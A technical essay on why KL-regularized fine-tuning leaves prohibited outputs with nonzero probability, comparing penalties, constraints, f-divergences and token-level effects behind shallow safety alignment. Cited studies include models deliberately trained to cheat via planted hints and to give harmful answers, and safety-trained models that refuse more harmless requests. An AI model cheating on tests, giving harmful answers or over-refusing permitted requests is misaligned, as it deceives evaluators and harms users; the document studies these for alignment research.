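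Even a long training run would rarely sample a prohibited output. The DeepSeek run took 10,400 steps with 512 responses per step, or 5.3 million responses. If the optimal policy had generated all of them from the running example's prompt, only two or three would have been prohibited.

Removing prohibited outputs entirely can add very little KL divergence, so a model's total divergence is weak evidence of whether any remain. The *Tulu 3* researchers were surprised that their 70-billion-parameter model's divergence stayed well below 1 throughout training. But that model started with 62.3% accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, and on a prompt with that success rate, removing every wrong answer would add only 0.47 nats.

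## What would make the probability exactly zero?

When the objective combines a finite penalty with a KL term, the best policy always keeps some probability on prohibited outputs. To make that probability exactly zero, developers have to change the objective or start from a different reference model. Several changes work in theory, but most also affect outputs that nobody wanted to remove.

### An infinite penalty

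If a prohibited output has a reward of minus infinity, the optimal policy gives it a probability of exactly zero. Any policy that gives it a nonzero probability has an expected reward of minus infinity. Raising the probability from zero still reduces the KL penalty at an initially infinite rate, but the total reduction is finite and cannot offset an infinite loss.

Many policies meet that condition, and the KL term chooses among them. Dymetman proves that the one closest to the reference is the filtered model, $\pi_{\text{filt}}$. For any policy $q$ that gives only acceptable outputs, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = (1-p)\,\pi_{\text{filt}}(y)$ wherever $q$ is above zero, so

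$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{filt}}) - \log(1-p)$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$, and the other term is zero only if $q$ is the filtered model. So if all acceptable outputs have the same reward, the filtered model is the optimum, with a KL divergence of $-\log(1-p)$. If their rewards differ, the optimum is the filtered model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$.

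An infinite reward is useless in an actual training run, because a single prohibited sample would make the update infinite or undefined. Developers can only raise $c$ or lower $\beta$, which has the same effect here. Dymetman's limit theorem describes what happens as $\beta$ falls to zero with a pass-or-fail reward. The probability of every output approaches its probability under the filtered model. So does the distribution as a whole, measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs. Here that distance equals the leftover probability exactly. The KL divergence with the filtered model first also goes to zero:

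$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{filt}} \,\|\, \pi^*) = \log\left(1 + \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{-c/\beta}\right)$$

In the running example, both quantities are about $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$, and halving $\beta$ reduces them to about $2.1 \times 10^{-11}$.

With the arguments swapped, however, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{filt}})$ is infinite for every $\beta$ above zero, because $\pi^*$ gives some probability to outputs to which the filtered model gives none. This holds even when the two distributions are so close that no realistic number of samples would distinguish them.

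### Training toward the filtered model

Because of that asymmetry, the filtered model can't replace $\pi^*$ in the training objective. KL-regularized training is equivalent to minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, and the replacement would change this to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{filt}})$. A standard language model gives every output some probability, including the prohibited outputs that have zero probability under $\pi_{\text{filt}}$, so the new objective is infinite whatever the model's parameters are. It is infinite both for a model that gives prohibited outputs half the time and for one that gives them once in a billion answers, so it provides no signal for training to favor the second.

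With the filtered model first, the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{filt}} \,\|\, \pi)$ is finite for any policy that can produce all of the filtered model's outputs, because it averages over only those outputs, which are all acceptable. If a policy matches the filtered model except that it gives prohibited outputs with total probability $\varepsilon$, the divergence is $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, which is roughly $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small.

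*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) trains models toward the filtered model using α-divergences, which range from this forward KL at $\alpha = 0$ to reverse KL at $\alpha = 1$. For $\alpha$ below 1, each unit of probability on incorrect outputs adds $1/(1-\alpha)$ to the divergence. This rate rises from 1 for forward KL to 1,000 at $\alpha = 0.999$, and becomes infinite at $\alpha = 1$. Each of these divergences is zero only when the policy equals the filtered model, so the optimal policy gives incorrect outputs a probability of exactly zero, if the network can represent that policy.

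Their algorithm samples responses from the current policy and checks each one. An incorrect response scores −1. A correct one scores

$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{filt}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1$$

so the algorithm favors correct answers that the policy gives less often than the filtered model would. Calculating this score requires the reference model's pass rate on the problem, which the software estimates from the same samples. The researchers also cap the score at 10, because training is unstable at small values of $\alpha$ without a cap.

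Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check step by step, using a 7-billion-parameter model and about 10,000 training problems. On 200 held-out problems, $\alpha = 0.25$ gave the best chance of finding at least one valid proof in 256 attempts, but $\alpha$ had to be at least 0.995 to match the single-attempt accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. So the trained models still wrote invalid proofs, although the target gives them zero probability, and the model trained with the setting that preserved the most variety wrote more of them. Kruszewski and colleagues consider this harmless for theorem proving but warn that weaker adherence to constraints could matter more when developers use such methods to align a model's behavior. Their evidence comes from one task and one base model.

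Dymetman gives a small example in which the gap is much larger. There are 27 possible sequences of three tokens, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The policy's choice of each token depends only on the previous token, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model. The reference model produces valid sequences about 35% of the time, and the policy with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model does so only about 39% of the time. KL-regularized training with a small $\beta$ gets close to 100%, but does so by giving nearly all the probability to one sequence. If the policy is too limited to match its target, a target that gives invalid sequences exactly zero probability can therefore produce more violations than an ordinary KL-regularized objective.

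### Removing the KL term

Without a KL term, the objective is just the expected reward. The marginal value of probability on an output is then its reward, however rare the output becomes, so moving probability from any output to a better one always raises the objective. Every optimal policy therefore gives penalized outputs zero probability, provided a better response exists. Adding an entropy bonus would make these probabilities nonzero again, because the infinite slope at zero probability comes from the entropy part of the KL term.

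The drawback is the degeneracy that Dymetman describes, in which different policies tie for the highest reward. In the running example, even a policy that produces only gibberish earns the maximum reward if the reward function does not penalize gibberish.

Setting $\beta$ to zero differs from making it very small. A policy that always gives one acceptable answer, whose reference probability is 0.001, has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference, compared with 0.01 nats for the filtered model. The filtered model therefore scores 0.69 higher on the objective at $\beta = 0.1$, and still scores higher at $\beta = 10^{-6}$, though only by about $7 \times 10^{-6}$. At $\beta = 0$ the two score the same. Dymetman's limit theorem therefore describes ever smaller positive values of $\beta$, and does not determine which policy a run with $\beta = 0$ will find.

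Dropping the KL term can also remove good answers the developers meant to keep, because answers that the reward model scores slightly below the best one get zero probability.

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training reasoning models, leaves out the KL term. It argues that the term is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. Without the KL term, the best policy gives wrong answers zero probability on any training question that the model can answer correctly. The trained model still gave wrong answers to new questions, scoring 50% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

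Other parts of the training recipe slow the approach to zero even on the training questions. *DAPO* samples 16 answers to each question and discards the question if all of them are right or all are wrong, because equal rewards give no update. If wrong answers have a probability of 1%, a group of 16 contains at least one about 15% of the time. At 0.01%, that falls to 0.16%, so the question rarely produces an update that could lower the probability further.

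The recipe also uses clipping, which limits how far one round of updates moves a token's probability. When the algorithm is making a token less likely, the incentive to lower its probability further disappears once it falls to 80% of its value at the start of the round. At that rate, going from 0.01 to one in a million takes 42 rounds, and no finite number of rounds reaches zero. *DAPO* loosens the limit on increases but keeps the limit on decreases, explaining that loosening the limit on decreases would push the probabilities of the tokens being made less likely to zero and narrow the range of outputs the model samples.

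### A cap on violations

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and require that prohibited outputs have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$. For any $\varepsilon$ above zero, this constraint leads to the same kind of policy as a penalty does.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to add a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\left(\pi(\text{prohibited}) - \varepsilon\right)$$

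For a fixed $\lambda$, this is the ordinary objective with an extra penalty of $\lambda$ on each prohibited output, so its solution is exponential reweighting. The cap only determines how large the multiplier $\lambda$ must be. If the reward itself doesn't penalize prohibited outputs, the multiplier equals the penalty that would bring the rate down to the cap, which is about 0.92 for a cap of one in a million with the running example's $p$ and $\beta$. The multiplier grows without limit as the cap approaches zero, so it has no finite value at $\varepsilon = 0$. In the original running example, $c = 1$ already brings the rate below one in a million, so this cap would change nothing and its multiplier would be zero.

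*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result for a minimum average safety score. The proof assumes Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy the constraint with a margin. The multiplier is then at most the objective lost by switching to that policy, divided by the margin. For the cap of one in a million, using the filtered model as that policy gives a bound of 1.02, close to the true value of 0.92. With a cap of zero, no policy has a margin, because none can give prohibited outputs less than 0% of the time. The filtered model still solves the problem, but no finite multiplier produces it.

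The same paper shows that developers can train for reward first and safety afterward, because the constrained optimum is the reward-trained policy multiplied by another exponential factor and rescaled. Neither step can introduce a zero. Some related methods adjust the multiplier during training, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit. If the limit is zero, a model that gives every output some probability always exceeds it, so an exact calculation would raise the multiplier forever. A real run would stop raising it once prohibited outputs no longer appeared in its samples.

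A cap usually applies to an average over prompts, so the probability of a prohibited output on a single prompt can be far above it. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, derive a finite multiplier and the same exponential form, and caution that their guarantee does not cover each prompt or response separately. Suppose again that one prompt in 10,000 is like the earlier hostile prompt, where the reference gives prohibited outputs 99.9% of the time, and the rest are like the running example. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an average cap of one in a million, the optimal policy still answers the hostile prompt with a prohibited output about once in 110 times.

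Reported violation rates can mislead in the same way. Latham and Moharrami trained a policy to choose between two candidate answers and required the average helpfulness score to meet a minimum. On test prompts, the estimated violation was zero to four decimal places, which means that the average met the minimum. Individual answers could still score well below it.

Setting a limit for every prompt is stricter. *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2024) sets a minimum pass rate $\delta$ on each prompt and applies the method to toxic language. If $\delta$ is below 1, the closest distribution that satisfies the limit still allows some toxic responses. At $\delta = 1$, that distribution is the filtered model. The method can build this distribution one token at a time by multiplying each token's probability by the chance that a response continuing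 with it will pass the check, and then rescaling.

Calculating that chance exactly takes too much computation, so a second network estimates it. The training loss combines ordinary language modeling with a KL penalty for distance from the estimated target, where the policy is the first argument of the divergence. With an exact target and $\delta = 1$, the penalty would be infinite for the reason Dymetman gives. The method presumably avoids this because the second network's estimates stay above zero, so the target is not quite the filtered model. Meng and colleagues explain that minimizing the loss produces a compromise between the current model and the target, so even this limit acts as a strong preference.

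### A different charge for drift

KL divergence belongs to a larger family, the f-divergences. Each one takes the ratio $t = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, applies a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, and averages the result over the reference model's outputs. KL divergence uses $f(t) = t\log t$. If such a divergence replaces KL in the objective, the marginal value of probability on an output is

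$$r(y) - \beta f'(t)$$

up to a constant that is the same for every output. What happens near zero depends on $f'(0)$, the slope of $f$ as the ratio approaches zero. If the slope is minus infinity, the first bit of probability on an output has infinite marginal value and no finite penalty can remove the output. This is the barrier condition. If the slope is finite, a large enough penalty produces an exact zero.

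Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, describe a divergence that meets the condition as a barrier that forces the optimal policy to give some probability to everything the reference can produce. Latham and Moharrami state the general rule that, at the optimum, all outputs with positive probability have the same marginal value $\tau$, and an output gets zero probability exactly when $r(y) - \beta f'(0) \le \tau$.

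Chi-squared divergence has a finite slope. With $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(t-1)^2$, the slope at zero is −1, and the charge is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

We can solve the running example by hand. Let $b$ be the share of the original prohibited probability that the policy keeps, so that its new total is $bp$. The acceptable outputs must then rise by a common factor of $(1-bp)/(1-p)$. Putting both ratios into the charge and simplifying gives the objective

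$$-c\,p\,b - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-b)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b = 1 - \frac{c(1-p)}{\beta}$$

The remaining probability falls linearly as the penalty grows. With $c = 0.05$, the policy keeps about half of the original probability, and with $c = 0.1$, it keeps 1% of it. The remaining probability reaches zero at $c = \beta/(1-p)$, about 0.101, and for any larger penalty the best policy is exactly the filtered model. Without the factor of one half in the definition, this threshold doubles. The running example's penalty of 1 is almost ten times what is needed. A cap of zero also works under this charge, because a multiplier of 0.101 is enough to enforce it.

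Forward KL, used as the charge for drift, behaves very differently. Kruszewski and colleagues measured forward KL from the filtered model, whereas the charge here is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, measured from the reference. It uses $f(t) = -\log t$, whose slope at zero is minus infinity, and even the total charge for removing an output is infinite. If $q$ is the leftover probability, the optimum satisfies

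$$\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q} = \frac{c}{\beta}$$

In the running example, $q$ is about $9.1 \times 10^{-4}$, or one answer in 1,100. That is almost 2,000 times the leftover under ordinary KL. The leftover falls roughly in proportion to $1/c$, so reducing it to one in a million would take a penalty of about 1,000, compared with 0.92 under ordinary KL.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists which common divergences meet the barrier condition. For six of these divergences, the table gives the probability left on the penalized output at the optimum, with $c = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for the running example's prompt and the hostile prompt. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two.

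| Charge for drift | Slope of $f$ at zero | Leftover, running example | Leftover, hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $-\infty$ | $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 4.3% |
| Forward KL | $-\infty$ | $9.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 10% |
| Jensen–Shannon | $-\infty$ | $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.0045% |
| Chi-squared plus KL | $-\infty$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 99.1% |
| Chi-squared | $-1$ | 0 | 98.9% |
| Total variation | $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ | 0 | 0 |

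The same $\beta$ does not mean the same strength under different divergences, so small differences between the rows mean little, but the chi-squared result on the hostile prompt is too large to dismiss. To remove the prohibited outputs there, the policy would have to make the acceptable ones a thousand times more likely than they are under the reference, and chi-squared divergence squares that ratio. The penalty needed for an exact zero, $\beta/(1-p)$, rises to 100, so a penalty of 1 hardly changes the policy. Chi-squared divergence therefore produces an exact zero where prohibited outputs were already rare, but has almost no effect where they were common.

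Total variation gives zero on both prompts. Moving a unit of probability from one output to another raises the penalty by at most $\beta$, however much has already moved, so the policy gives zero probability to every output that scores more than $\beta$ below the best one. This brings back most of the problem with $\beta = 0$, since good answers with slightly lower scores also get zero probability. Total variation also does not determine how the probability removed from these outputs should be divided among the rest. Chi-squared divergence has a milder form of the problem, in which a rare but acceptable answer gets zero probability if its reward is more than about $\beta$ below that of the usual answers.

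Huang and colleagues chose chi-squared divergence because it limits how much fine-tuning can raise the probability of an output that a faulty reward model overrates. Under KL, the optimal policy can multiply an output's probability by a factor on the order of $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the range of the reward. Under their penalty, the factor is on the order of $1 + R/\beta$. At $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these expressions are about 22,000 and 11.

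Exact zeros are an obstacle for a variant of direct preference optimization that has to recover each response's reward from the ratio between the policy and the reference. If the policy gives both a slightly bad response and a terrible one zero probability, both ratios are zero and the rewards can't be recovered. Adding KL divergence back to the regularizer keeps every ratio positive, so each ratio corresponds to a single reward, up to a constant. This requires only a small change to the algorithm, replacing $\log t$ with $t + \log t$, where $t$ is the ratio.

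The KL term can be very weak, because the designers' guarantees hold for any positive weight on it, up to full weight. They need the term only to recover the reward. In the running example, the leftover probability is $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ at full weight and about $10^{-41}$ at a tenth of that weight. It is still positive, but its size depends on a term the designers added for convenience.

Wu, Shi and colleagues also restrict their analysis to divergences with a barrier, because the optimal policy then has a single simple formula. Methods that train directly on preferences by inverting such a formula therefore tend to rule out exact zeros from the start, even if nobody wants to keep the prohibited outputs.

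### A reference model that already gives zero

If the reference gives an output zero probability, the KL-regularized optimum does too, even without a penalty. Latham and Moharrami note that one can then restrict the problem to outputs within the reference's support. Chi-squared divergence also preserves these zeros, because it is infinite if the fine-tuned model gives such an output any probability.

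Some other penalties do not preserve zeros in the reference. Whether a penalty does depends on the slope of $f$ as the ratio becomes very large, which is infinite for KL and chi-squared divergence but finite for forward KL, Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation. If the slope is finite, so is the penalty for giving an output that the reference never gives, and a reward model that overrates such an output could make its probability nonzero again. Creating zeros and preserving them are therefore separate properties, and of the six penalties in the table, only chi-squared divergence has both.

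In practice, it is hard to find a reference model that assigns zero probability to the right outputs. Standard language models compute their probabilities with softmax, which gives every token some probability, so they have no zeros to preserve. The filtered model has the right zeros, but using it as the reference would make the KL penalty infinite for every softmax policy. Training toward the filtered model directly has the same problem.

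Removing prohibited text from the training data before training the reference model lowers the probability of such outputs but does not make it zero. Meng and colleagues point out that a model fine-tuned on data without toxic text may still respond offensively to a toxic prompt, because the cleaned data contains nothing like that prompt.

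## Where in a response does the penalty act?

Meng and colleagues built the filtered model one token at a time, and the KL-regularized optimum works in almost the same way. The reward applies to whole responses, but the model generates them token by token, so the penalty has to act through the next-token probabilities. The optimal policy changes those probabilities only where the choice of token affects how the response is likely to end.

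### From whole responses to single tokens

Let $s$ be a partial response, meaning the prompt and the tokens so far. Let $W(s)$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's completions of $s$:

$$W(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp(r(y)/\beta) \mid y \text{ starts with } s\right]$$

Before the first token, $W$ is the partition function $Z$. For a complete response, it is just $\exp(r/\beta)$.

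The best policy multiplies the reference probability of every response by $\exp(r/\beta)/Z$. Adding up the results for all responses that start with $s$ gives the probability that the best policy passes through $s$:

$$\pi^*(s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,W(s)}{Z}$$

The probability of a next token $t$ is the total for $s$ followed by $t$, divided by the total for $s$. $Z$ cancels, which leaves

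$$\pi^*(t \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(t \mid s)\,\frac{W(s,t)}{W(s)}$$

Fine-tuning multiplies a token's probability by the ratio of $W$ after the token to $W$ at $s$, so the token becomes more likely if $W$ rises and less likely if it falls. Over a full response, the intermediate values of $W$ cancel and the product of these ratios is $\exp(r/\beta)/Z$.

Zhang proves the same formula in terms of $\beta \log W(s)$, the "soft value" of a partial response. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reaches an equivalent result, that the log ratio between the best policy and the reference at each token equals the change in a running score for the response.

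If acceptable responses have reward 0 and prohibited ones have reward $-c$, then $W(s) = 1 - q(s)(1 - e^{-c/\beta})$, where $q(s)$ is the probability that the reference model produces a prohibited output when it continues from $s$. When $c$ is much larger than $\beta$, $W(s)$ is close to $1 - q(s)$, the probability of an acceptable output, which is the factor that Meng and colleagues' method applies to each token.

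The formula assumes that the reward arrives at the end and that the policy alone determines what comes next. The second assumption fails for a model that calls tools with random outputs, because reweighting whole transcripts would also change the probabilities of those outputs. Zhang's more general version keeps those probabilities fixed and averages over the outputs.

### A two-token example

Suppose the reference model picks A as the first token with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7. Half of the completions after A are prohibited, and none after B are, so the reference model gives prohibited outputs 15% of the time. This rate differs from the running example, but $c/\beta$ is still 10. Before the first token, $W$ is about 0.850.

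| Choice | Reference probability | $W$ after the choice | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.176 |
| B first | 0.7 | 1 | 0.824 |
| Prohibited branch after A | 0.5 | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Acceptable branch after A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.99995 |

The leftover probability is $0.176 \times 4.5 \times 10^{-5}$, or about $8.0 \times 10^{-6}$, the same as the odds formula gives for $p = 0.15$. Most of the reduction happens at the second token. A keeps more than half of its original probability because the policy can still avoid the prohibited branch afterwards. That branch becomes about 11,000 times less likely once the response has started with A. (A sampler that cuts off unlikely tokens would remove it altogether.)

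The KL divergence is also a sum over tokens. The first token contributes 0.040 nats, and the second contributes 0.122 after weighting by how often the policy starts with A. So the formula does not inherently concentrate the change at the first token. If A instead had a reference probability of 0.15 and always led to a prohibited output, the remaining probability of a prohibited output would still be $8.0 \times 10^{-6}$, but the whole change would happen at the first token.

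Replacing $W$ with the exponential of the average reward would be a mistake. With $c = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the average reward after A is −0.5, so the factor is $e^{-5}$ and A's probability would fall to 0.3% instead of 17.6%. Zhang points out that this is a different policy, the one that the main token-level algorithm in the same paper targets at each update. It leaves even less probability on the prohibited branch, about $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$, but it also almost never produces the acceptable responses that start with A.

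### When nothing later can change the outcome

Now suppose that every completion of $s$ has the same reward, $r_0$. Then $W(s)$ and $W(s,t)$ both equal $\exp(r_0/\beta)$, so their ratio is 1 for every token $t$, and the best policy continues exactly as the reference model would, even if $r_0$ is extremely low. If the first five tokens of a prohibited response already guarantee the penalty, the policy makes that five-token sequence much less likely, but once those tokens have been generated, it gives each later token the same conditional probability as the reference model does.

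*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) considers agents for which many different texts count as the same action. The KL divergence then splits into one part for the choice of action and another for the choice of text within that action. If the reward depends only on the action, changing the relative probabilities of texts within an action increases the second part without increasing the reward.

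Whether later tokens can still avoid the penalty depends on the reward. One reward function might penalize any response that contains a dangerous sentence, so nothing written after that sentence can remove the penalty. Another might not penalize a response that starts badly but then breaks off and refuses. Suppose the reference model breaks off this way once in a thousand times. With $c/\beta = 10$, the optimal policy would do so about 96% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the earlier hostile prompt. So if a trained model continues a bad response, either the reward didn't favor stopping or training never reached the optimum at that point.

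The second explanation is quite plausible because such mistakes barely lower the objective. If the policy copies the reference model after that bad start, instead of breaking off as the best policy would, the objective from that point on is 0.31 lower. But if only one answer in a million starts that way, the average over all answers falls by about $3 \times 10^{-7}$.

### Where trained models differ from their starting points

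In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the pretrained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained versions. They paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer from another model, then measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of each model's two versions along the answer. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

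Qi and colleagues also found that opening a response with a refusal usually keeps the rest of it harmless. The pretrained Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% to 16.4% when its response began with a refusal phrase, depending on the phrase. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. If the opening words largely determine whether a response is harmful, $W$ varies mainly there, and the formula predicts the pattern they observed.

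However, the match is not a clean test of the formula, because these models went through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. Some of the early difference may come from imitating human refusals rather than from the penalty.

Other kinds of reinforcement learning produce a similar pattern. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two models on either mathematics or instructions with checkable constraints, then compared each trained model with its starting model on three benchmarks. The difference was largest at the first token in all 12 combinations of model, training task and benchmark. On AIME problems, it was 9.8 to 106.7 times the difference in the interior of the response. At the positions that changed most, 89.3% to 99.4% of the trained models' top choices were already among the starting model's top three,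 so training mostly reweighted options that were already likely. But after training on instructions, the top choice for the first token on AIME problems had an average probability before training of only 1.9% in one model and 0.4% in the other.

In that last case, training on instructions moved the models' mathematical answers away from step-by-step openings, and correct answers became harder to find by repeated sampling. The formula doesn't account for this because it leaves out the network's shared parameters, through which a reward on one task changed the first token on another.

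If the important choice comes later in the response, the change should come later too. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a format in which the model assesses the user's intent, writes down a decision to comply or refuse, and only then replies. In one version, the reward depends only on whether the decision is right and the reply is not empty. Almost every reply after a correct decision therefore earns the same reward, so the formula predicts that the reply should follow the reference model. Ma and colleagues found that the effect of training was indeed concentrated in the short deliberation before the reply. Average safety across five multi-turn benchmarks rose from 66.3% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 71.8% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Both models also refused more harmless requests.

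KL divergence from the base model is not always concentrated early in the response. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained reasoning models for safety and found high divergence throughout their responses to safety prompts, but little on general ones. A long chain of reasoning may leave the outcome open for longer, which would fit the formula. Training may also have changed the style of the reasoning in ways the reward did not require, and a KL curve alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

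### Why training stops at the opening

The formula describes the best policy but not how training approaches it. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) analyzes the training signal for the same objective, written as $\lambda$ times expected harm plus the KL divergence. With harm scored from 0 to 1, $\lambda$ corresponds to $c/\beta$.

Young tracks the expected harm of a response as each token appears. The average squared change at position $t$ is the harm information, $I_t$, and these values add up to the total variance in harm. In the two-token example, the reference model has $I_1 = 0.0525$ and $I_2 = 0.075$. The harm term's contribution to the gradient at a position is the covariance between the expected harm after the token and the direction in parameter space that makes that token more likely. If every available token leaves the expected harm unchanged, this covariance is zero.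 Young calls the last position that can affect harm the harm horizon and proves that later positions receive no training signal from harm.

For small $\lambda$, Young also shows that the KL divergence at each position is at most on the order of $\lambda^2 I_t$. Realistic penalties are too large for this result to predict the actual divergence. In the example, the corresponding estimate, $\lambda^2 I_t/2$, gives a total of 6.4 nats at $\lambda = 10$, whereas the exact total is 0.16. The estimate does correctly put more of the divergence at the second token.

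Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well they are optimized. This is too strong if a response can still recover from a harmful opening, because the opening then doesn't settle how harmful the response will be, and the best policy may differ greatly from the reference late in the response. But the gradient averages over partial responses that the current policy generates, so as harmful openings become rarer, training includes fewer cases where the model could recover from one. Qi and colleagues had given a similar explanation: a model that always opens with a refusal receives almost no penalty for what it would have done after a harmful opening. Young reports no experiments and acknowledges that the theorem shows where training applies pressure, not where behavior changes.

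*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, which applies to supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest with some confidence. Gradients through softmax shrink as the probability of one token approaches 1, so training on the later tokens of a refusal changes the model little. This could explain why the effect of training is concentrated in the early tokens even when the loss scores every token, a case that Young's argument about a harm score does not cover.

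Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that the later tokens are almost certain. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the measured probabilities rose sharply after the opening, but the paper treats values of around 0.5 as high for ordinary language. At 0.5, the proof's bound on the gradient is no smaller than the constant it started with, so the measurements support the general idea more than the theorem.

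### Training on what happens after a bad start

If the missing signal is the problem, training can supply it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on 256 examples of responses that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, mixed with ordinary instructions. The model then diverged substantially more from the base model at later tokens and became much less likely to continue a harmful response. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

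*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning instead and tested whether the effect survived further training. The researchers created two misbehaving versions of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. One cheated on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints to wrong answers. The other learned to write insecure code and, as a side effect, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Their method, PEARL, adds the beginnings of misbehaving responses to GRPO training. The policy completes each response, and the reward depends only on the part the policy wrote, so it can still score well after a bad start.

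The table gives the rates of misbehavior after suppression and again after further training on the data that had caused the misbehavior. This further training used 2,000 examples for cheating and 18,000 for harmful answers. "Supervised recovery" trains on written corrections to the same kind of partial responses. For harmful answers, GRPO and PEARL began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

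| Method | Cheating, suppressed | Cheating, retrained | Harmful answers, suppressed | Harmful answers, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Supervised recovery | 8.4% | 35.4% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

PEARL used up to three times as many samples per prompt as GRPO. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of samples, the rate of harmful answers after retraining was still 0.12% with PEARL and 1.5% with GRPO. The supervised recovery results suggest that seeing bad starts is not enough, and that having the policy practice its own continuations also matters.

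The formula explains why a reward on the new part should change behavior after a bad start, but not why the change lasts, because it describes the optimum of one objective and retraining optimizes another. It also does not apply to the cheating experiments, which had no KL term. He and colleagues suggest that later training pushes a model back into partly misbehaving states that ordinary reinforcement learning had rarely visited. PEARL's advantage did not hold on the smaller Qwen3-4B, where supervised fine-tuning suppressed cheating more durably after 2,000 retraining examples, possibly because its training data targeted the planted hints directly.

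## Can a softmax network reach zero?

A standard language model cannot give any token exactly zero probability, apart from rounding errors, whatever objective its developers choose. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the network computes an unbounded score $z_k$, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential of a finite logit is always positive, so softmax gives every token, and therefore every response, a positive probability. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) includes an example with three tokens that have scores of 3, 2 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%.

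Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two options, a probability of $p$ requires a gap of $\log((1-p)/p)$, which is 13.8 for one in a million and 27.6 for one in a trillion. Each further tenfold reduction in probability adds about 2.3 to the gap, and a probability of zero would require an infinite gap.

With a large vocabulary, a token can reach a given low probability with a smaller gap between its logit and the largest one, because many other tokens also take a share of the probability. Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019) show in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* that the logarithm of the softmax denominator exceeds the largest logit by at most $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. For 100,000 tokens, $\log n$ is about 11.5, so a probability of one in a million requires a gap of between 2.3 and 13.8. The gap is close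 to 13.8 when one token has nearly all the probability.

Softmax is therefore a second source of leftover probability, independent of the KL term. In the running example, treated as a choice between two options, the KL-regularized optimum has a logit gap of 14.6, of which 4.6 comes from the reference model and 10 from the penalty. A softmax can represent this gap exactly. Without the KL term, the best policy gives prohibited outputs zero probability, which no finite logits can represent, so training can keep raising the expected reward without ever reaching the maximum.

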